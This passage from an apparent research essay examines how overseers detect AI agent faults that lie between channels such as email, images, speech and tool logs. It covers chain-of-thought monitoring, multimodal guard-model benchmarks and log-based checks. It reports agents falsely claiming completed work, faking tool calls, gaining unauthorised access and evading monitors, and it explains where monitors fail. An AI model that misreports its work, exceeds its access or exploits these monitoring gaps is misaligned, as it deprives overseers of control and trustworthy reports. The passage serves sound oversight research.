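The premise that a single-channel check cannot detect a faulty relation is almost a matter of logic, as the day-and-night example showed. A checker who knows the price of the chairs could find the fault in the invoice, but only by comparing the invoice with a price list, which is a second source.

A more serious reply is that the agent's log may already bring the channels together. It could hold the text of the email, the amount of the payment and the words of the phone call, so a monitor could compare them all by reading one file. This may make the comparison easy for the overseer, but it does not refute the premise, because the monitor would still be reading several channels stored in one place.

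Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that the surrounding software records tool calls as they happen, so the agent does not write the log the way it writes its plan and final report. A fact-checker with a found video rarely has a comparable record. This is probably the most important difference between the two problems, and it makes the overseer's job easier.

But real logs are less complete than this suggests. An agent's log records what the connected software reported, and *ExecWeave* (2026) warns that it can omit lower-level effects. If the agent started a script that made two payments, the log might show only that the script ran. The operating system may have a fuller record, but matching the two by time is risky when several agents are working at once, because one agent may be blamed for another's action. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that links an agent's stated intentions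 to its low-level actions. The tool uses a language model to interpret the combined record, and that model could also make mistakes.

Images and speech add further gaps to the log. It may contain the name of the attached image but not the £1,840 shown in it. Some voice agents write a reply that a separate program speaks, so the words can go straight into the log. Others produce sound directly, so the overseer needs an accurate transcript. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) adds that privacy rules often limit logging, and that sound, video frames and the state of the screen can fall out of sync.

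Even a perfect record of an agent's actions may not show whether they worked. *Voice Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes between producing a tool call, sending it and finding out what happened afterwards. For example, in one accounting task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test for general-purpose agents, the agent posts an invoice and the system replies only that it has been "submitted". The agent has to check the ledger to find out what happened. If it told the finance manager "I've paid the invoice" based only on that reply, it could be wrong, even though its log showed a payment request.

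Which records the overseer compares also matters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents strayed from their plans, the more their final reports resembled the plan instead of what they had done (a correlation of 0.55). An overseer who compared only the plan and the report might therefore find close agreement even when the log showed that the agent had done something else, so at least one of the records has to come from a source other than the agent.

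### Safeguards that already compare

Many companies have another safeguard that compares the channels, contrary to the argument's premise. Accountants have long used three-way matching, paying an invoice only if it agrees with the purchase order and the record of goods received. *AGIBenchmark* includes this as a task, in which an agent matches six invoices line by line. In the example, the purchase order gives £185 per chair, so an invoice charging £230 would fail the check.

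But matching covers only the documents that enter the payment process. The agent might submit the correct invoice for payment and attach the wrong one to its email. The manager would then have a false document on file, even though the payment was right. Matching is also a weaker safeguard if an AI model does it. *FinBalance* (2026), for instance, reports a 60% detection rate for invoices whose own figures did not add up.

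Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that ask for approval before sensitive steps such as payments. A manager who saw £1,840 on the approval screen might remember the £1,480 in the email, but the screen would not compare the two amounts. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what each participant in a transaction was shown, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). Those records can help in a dispute, but they do not stop an agent from buying something its user never approved.

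Overseers can also intervene in ways that examiners of a found recording cannot. They could rerun the agent on the same bill in a test system. If it attached the right invoice this time, the difference between the runs would expose the mistake, though a systematic error would appear in both.

Restricting the agent may work better. The company could store the amount once and have ordinary software fill it in on the email, the invoice image and the payment, so that all three match. This suits routine bills more than open-ended tasks, and the agent could still say something untrue on the phone. If the stored amount were wrong, it would also be wrong in all three places.

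### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. An overseer who read "I'll attach the earlier invoice" in that reasoning would not need to compare any amounts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for this monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the text must be readable, and it must reflect the computation the model performs. The monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour, and must do so better with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

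Some of these conditions have become less secure. Davies and Bearman note that in September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also reported difficulties with their newest models. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that the model does this in ordinary use.

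Customers also can't always see a model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could provide fuller text, but left it out by default for some of its most advanced models. A customer with only a summary would also need to check whether the summary, itself written by an AI, is accurate.

Reading the reasoning also doesn't remove the need to compare. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from a model's computation to its written reasoning to its actions, with limits at each link. An agent could reason correctly about the £1,480 bill and then attach the wrong file. If it never noticed the mistake, even honest and readable reasoning would contain no sign of it.

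### Adding more checks of the same kind

Overseers usually rely on several safeguards at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and do so independently, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion cases. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise recommends several layers of monitoring, in the hope that their failures will be uncorrelated.

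Checks that each read only one channel do not fail independently when the fault is a mismatch between channels. Ten such checks could all work as designed and still pass the email, the invoice and the phone call. Adding a program that compares the invoice with the purchase order would help more than adding an eleventh check of the email.

### What survives

The original conclusion was too broad because it rested on the assumption that nothing else would compare the channels. The argument still supports a conditional claim, that a fault between two channels can go unseen where no safeguard compares them with each other or compares either one with a reliable record. This condition has to be checked separately for each agent and task. It probably doesn't hold for supplier payments at a company that uses three-way matching, but it may well hold for what the same company's agent says on the phone.

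The evidence is strongest for mismatches between an agent's reports and its actions. It is thinner for faults spread across text, images and speech, as in the invoice example. In either case, the overseer is usually better placed than someone examining a found video, because the company can decide in advance which records to keep and which to compare. Here the useful comparisons would be these:

| Comparison | What it could reveal |
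|---|---|
| Email with invoice image | The £360 difference |
| Invoice image with purchase order | The extra £45 per chair |
| Phone call with bank record | Whether the agent made a payment |
| Bank record with purchase order | Whether it paid the right amount |
| Email with the agent's own plan | Possibly nothing, since the agent wrote both |

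## What tests of multimodal models and monitors show

Giving one program access to every channel doesn't guarantee that it will compare them. Researchers have tested whether programs do this mainly with models that judge whether a picture and its text are harmful and with monitors that read an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Far less research covers agents that speak, click and produce images in the same task.

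### Harmless picture, harmless words

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) introduced a collection of 10,000 memes, which they built at Facebook to test whether AI models can combine pictures with words. In their example, "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a photograph of roses and an insult over a skunk. Annotators rebuilt real memes with licensed photographs and rated them for hate speech. For the hateful ones, they then looked for a small change to the picture that would make the meme harmless, and for a small change to the words that would do the same.

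A detector that reads only the words must give the same label to a hateful meme and to its harmless version with a new picture, so it gets one of them wrong. Of every 100 memes in the test set, 40 are hateful only when the words and picture are combined, 10 are hateful in the words or picture alone, 20 are harmless versions with a new picture, 20 are harmless versions with new words, and 10 are unrelated harmless memes. If each altered meme's hateful partner is also in the test set, a words-only detector makes at least 20 mistakes per 100 memes, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%, and the same limit applies to a picture-only detector. The altered memes are a weaker control than the day-and-night example, where a test of one channel could do no better than chance.

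| Who or what judged the memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture alone, better of two networks | 52.7% |
| Words alone | 62.8% |
| Average of separate picture and word scores | 63.2% |
| Best joint network | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

Averaging the picture and word scores gained 0.4 points over using the words alone, less than the variation between training runs. Most networks that combined picture and words at an earlier stage did better, but the best of them was still 15 points behind people. The networks are long out of date, but the paired design is still useful, and many later tests lack it.

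### Requests that are dangerous only in combination

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) examines the same problem in questions that people ask an AI model, rather than in memes. One of its topics is flying kites near power lines. A photograph of a field with power lines is harmless, and so is a request for tips on flying a kite higher. But if a model given both offers tips without warning about the lines, someone who follows them could be electrocuted.

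The researchers wrote 167 such cases by hand. Their attempt to generate more with GPT-4o shows how hard good cases are to make. The model produced 1,019 questions from 2,000 photographs, and 964 passed a check that the words alone led to a safe answer. Human reviewers kept only 102, because many of the rest were too easy or gave away what was in the picture.

Commercial safety filters passed nearly all the cases. Microsoft's filter for GPT-4V rated 94.76% of them safe, and Google's filter for Gemini rated the harm negligible in 95.96%. The models also often gave unsafe answers. Human judges rated 53.29% of GPT-4V's answers to the hand-written cases safe, the best result among 15 models. The median for the other models was 23.65%.

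A model can raise its safety score by refusing everything, so the researchers also counted answers that were both safe and useful. On the hand-written cases, GPT-4o gave such answers 46.7% of the time and Gemini 1.5 did so 45.5% of the time. GPT-4V graded the answers for both figures, and its safety judgments matched human ones about 82% of the time.

### What guard models catch now

A guard model screens requests before another model answers them. The guard in *OmniGuard* (2025), for example, accepts any combination of text, pictures, video and sound, and returns a verdict, the kind of harm and a written explanation. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in this role, some of them specialised guards and others general models instructed to act as guards.

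The 15 models flagged an average of 39% of the cases from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, ranging from 5% to 73%. All these cases are unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%, and the detection rates mean little without the false-alarm rates. This table includes false-alarm rates for ordinary questions about pictures, harmless pictures with wording typical of attacks on AI models, and requests in which a blank picture replaced the original.

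| Model | Combined dangers caught | False alarms: ordinary questions | False alarms: suspicious wording | False alarms: blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 21% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 2% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 69% | 93% | 79% | 99% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| MultiGuard | 51% | 0% | 84% | 79% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 3% | 0% |

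Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 93% of ordinary questions, so its 69% score for catching combined dangers, which appears to be among the best, is not evidence of understanding. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught almost as many dangers as GuardReasoner-Omni-7B with far fewer false alarms, which suggests that it was combining picture and words to some extent.

The blank-picture test resembles MOZAIC's test with the sound removed. MultiGuard flagged 79% of requests whose picture was blank, so it can hardly have been relying on what the pictures showed. A rate of 0% is better, but it shows only that the model responds to the picture, which it could do without relating the picture to the words.

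OmniGuard-7B caught 71% of the cases in another collection, where the words are safe but the picture is harmful. It caught 8% when the harm came only from the combination of words and picture.

Much of the variation between guards seems to come from how readily they flag any input. OmniGuard-7B and the model in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) both started from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which caught 29% of the combined dangers and wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless pictures with suspicious wording. Further training raised these figures to 73% and 74% for the GuardReasoner model and lowered them to 8% and 3% for OmniGuard.

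Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained a larger model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, as a guard. Its detection of combined dangers rose from 37% to 49%, but its false alarms rose from 25% to 47% on suspicious wording and from 19% to 49% on blank pictures. An operator might have got some of that extra detection by lowering a threshold.

These results don't show what the newest models can do, because Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025 and Google has since released several successors. The 2024 study also measured whether a model's answer was safe, which is a different test, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't give a rate of progress. I still think the better models have narrowed the gap, since Gemini 2.5 Flash caught seven in ten cases while rarely flagging ordinary questions. But it missed the rest even though the collection had been public for two years.

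A second test supports the view that combining pictures and text is a separate difficulty for models. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 8,187 picture-text pairs. Accuracy was above 90% when one part was clearly harmful by itself, but between 20% and 55% when the verdict depended on reading the two together. Some of that drop may come from borderline cases, which would be hard to label in any form.

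### Tests that one channel can pass

Good results on other multimodal safety tests can be misleading because the text of a question often describes the danger in the picture. If a question mentions the bomb in a photograph, a model can refuse without looking at it. *VLSBench* (2024) showed how common this was by training models on text alone to refuse harmful requests. The models then did well on several popular multimodal tests. *CSR-Bench* (2026) criticizes more recent safety scores for the same reason, including the very high ones Google published for Gemini 3 Pro.

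*MSTS* (2025) has 400 unsafe prompts that combine a picture with text. It also compared two models' answers to these prompts with their answers to text-only versions. Both models gave unsafe answers more often when part of the meaning was in the picture. They also misunderstood those prompts more often, so some of the failures may come from misreading the picture rather than from poor judgement about safety.

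The most useful recent design is in *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which builds sets of four cases by pairing each of two pictures with each of two requests. The researchers specify which of the four should change the verdict. Suppose the pictures show an empty field and a field with power lines, and the requests ask about flying a kite and about painting the view. Only flying a kite near the power lines calls for a warning. A model that reacts to power lines alone will also warn the painter, and one that reacts to kites alone will also warn people flying them in the empty field.

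*SafeGRPO* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. The model has to write one verdict on the picture, another on the words and a third on their combined meaning before it answers. These verdicts would also help an overseer see whether the model misread a part or failed to connect the parts.

Adding sound did not make the guard models worse. Wang and colleagues report that the models detected an average of 89% of unsafe requests that combined text, a picture and sound, compared with 83% for text and a picture. The average was 93% for text, video and sound, although the models caught only 42% of unsafe videos presented alone. In much of this material, however, the test's creators had moved a harmful request from text into another modality, so the sound may have contained the harmful part in a form the guards could recognise. A test of whether guards can detect harm that arises only from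 combining all three parts would need parts that are harmless alone and in any pair.

### Monitors that read actions, reasoning or both

An agent's written reasoning provides a second way to check what it does. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), drawing partly on work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use the reasoning to tell if a model is taking dangerous actions.

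In theory, a second view can't hurt. Any test of the actions is also a test of actions and reasoning together that happens to ignore the reasoning. In the notation used earlier, with *A* for the actions and *R* for the reasoning,

TV(*A*) ≤ TV(*A*, *R*)

where TV is the distance between honest and misbehaving runs. The two sides are equal if, among runs with the same actions, the reasoning reads the same whether or not the agent was misbehaving. An agent that attaches the wrong file without noticing is such a case. Real monitors can still get worse with more to read, as Qwen3-Omni did at judging voices when it also received the pictures.

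Giving a monitor a second channel can greatly improve detection. *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) studied agents with a hidden harmful task. Under ordinary conditions, monitors that read only the agents' reasoning detected about 96% to 98% of cases, while monitors that read only their actions detected 8% to 20%, a difference of at least 76 percentage points. Adding the actions to a monitor that already read the reasoning could catch at most another 4% of cases. These rates apply to models that were not trying to hide their reasoning, and they don't measure how many honest runs the monitors flagged.

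*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compares monitors with and without access to agents' reasoning, using records of simulated tasks. Access helped when an agent openly described a forbidden side task in its reasoning but its tool calls showed no sign of it. The paper still focuses on monitoring actions, because reasoning is sometimes unavailable and sometimes inaccurate. A flag based on reasoning also needs follow-up, since an agent may write down a plan it never carries out.

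The action view can also become less informative as models change. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing each word. The researchers put a cue in the prompt and examined whether the response showed its influence. Monitors given only the final answer did much worse than those given the reasoning or all the messages. In several examples from one small model, extra loops shortened the final answer and removed its explanation of how the cue had affected it, but the reasoning still included that explanation. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and don't treat them as evidence of deliberate concealment. The "actions" in this study were written answers, so the result may not carry over to tool calls.

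Reviewing a model's reasoning has also been useful in practice. In 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used an AI program to review GPT-5's reasoning as part of its assessment of the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating. It also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

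These tests don't measure whether an agent's reasoning agrees with its final output. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* leaves that to separate evaluations, and gives the example of a model that plans a safe response and then produces a harmful one. A monitor could therefore score very well on these tests and still miss an agent that reasons about one amount and pays another.

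### Checking a report against the log

To find false claims of completed work, a checker can split an agent's report into single claims and work out what the log would have to contain if each were true. For the claim "all 240 tests pass", the log should show a command that ran the tests and output that counted 240 passes. The claim is unsupported if there is no such command, and contradicted if the output lists three failures. Even a clean test run proves little if the agent changed the code afterwards.

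The rates depend on what the researchers divide by. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents falsely claimed a full review in 52.8% of the runs in which they had left a file unread, or about 36% of all runs. The 10.3% in *Babysitting AI Agents* is a share of users' complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents make false claims.

Collections of incidents have the same limitation. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots cases of agent misbehaviour by how deceptive they were and how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions. The plot helps show how bad the behaviour can get, but calculating how often it happens would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

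The checker's errors can also distort a rate. In the 99 cases that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, relying on the AI model would have put the share of unsupported claims at 33%, when the true share was 64%.

### When the logs are incomplete

Comparison with a log also fails if the investigator has the wrong logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The network addresses in the logs showed that systems outside the test were at risk, which someone who read only the instructions would have missed.

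Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 logs for runs with internet access, and disclosed three incidents. The search had missed a set of logs, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those logs contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million logs for signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

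Outside investigators had similar trouble with a larger incident, in which about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined roughly 1,300 very long logs. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the AI programs helping them repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident. The main findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

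At least 96 of the logs contained faked tool calls that had succeeded. This weakens a main advantage of logs, which is that the agent doesn't write them. An investigator would want to check important entries against records from the receiving system, such as a bank or mail server.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the more detailed public accounts of how a developer monitors its own agents. Its appendix on internal monitoring covers automated review of logs after the event, tests of that review, and measures that can stop an action, such as isolated computing environments, classifiers that block requests, and checks on proposed code changes. The appendix is organised by when a check takes place and has no separate section on agents that speak or operate screens.

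Anthropic published the report on 14 August and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misaligned models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

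The review was itself a single-channel check, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge its reasoning but could not compare its statements with the underlying logs. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording, and kept its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future, after Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. With a sample of logs, reviewers could check for themselves how often the monitoring misses something.

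### The missing test

There appears to be no published test of whether a monitor can compare what an agent says aloud, shows in images and does through tools or on a screen. Several studies cover part of the problem. Meyer and colleagues compared voice agents' words with their tool calls, but they were testing the agents, not a monitor. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) presents a guard model that reads a question, including any picture in it, together with the reasoning and the answer. The model judges answers to questions, not the actions of an agent.

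Other recent collections test models that can both read and generate images. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) has a category in which a picture and text are each safe alone but harmful together, and *UniSAFE* (2026) splits a harmful instruction between picture and text. In both tasks the combination is in the model's input, whereas an agent's overseer would have to look for it in the agent's output.

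The missing test could be modeled on the sets of four in *Guarding with Judgment*. Suppose a customer is happy to take either of two trains. An agent books one by clicking through a website, then phones the customer to say which.

| | Screen shows the 9:15 booked | Screen shows the 10:15 booked |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent says "the 9:15"** | True | False |
| **Agent says "the 10:15"** | False | True |

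With equal numbers of all four combinations, a monitor given only the call or only the screen can't exceed 50% accuracy. Researchers could measure the false-alarm rate on the two true combinations, which use the same calls and screens as the false ones. They could then silence the call or blank the screen, as Wang and colleagues did with pictures, and see whether a successful monitor's accuracy drops to chance. They would also need cases in which the agent corrects itself later in the call, so that a monitor could not pass by comparing the first time stated in the call with the first time shown on the screen.
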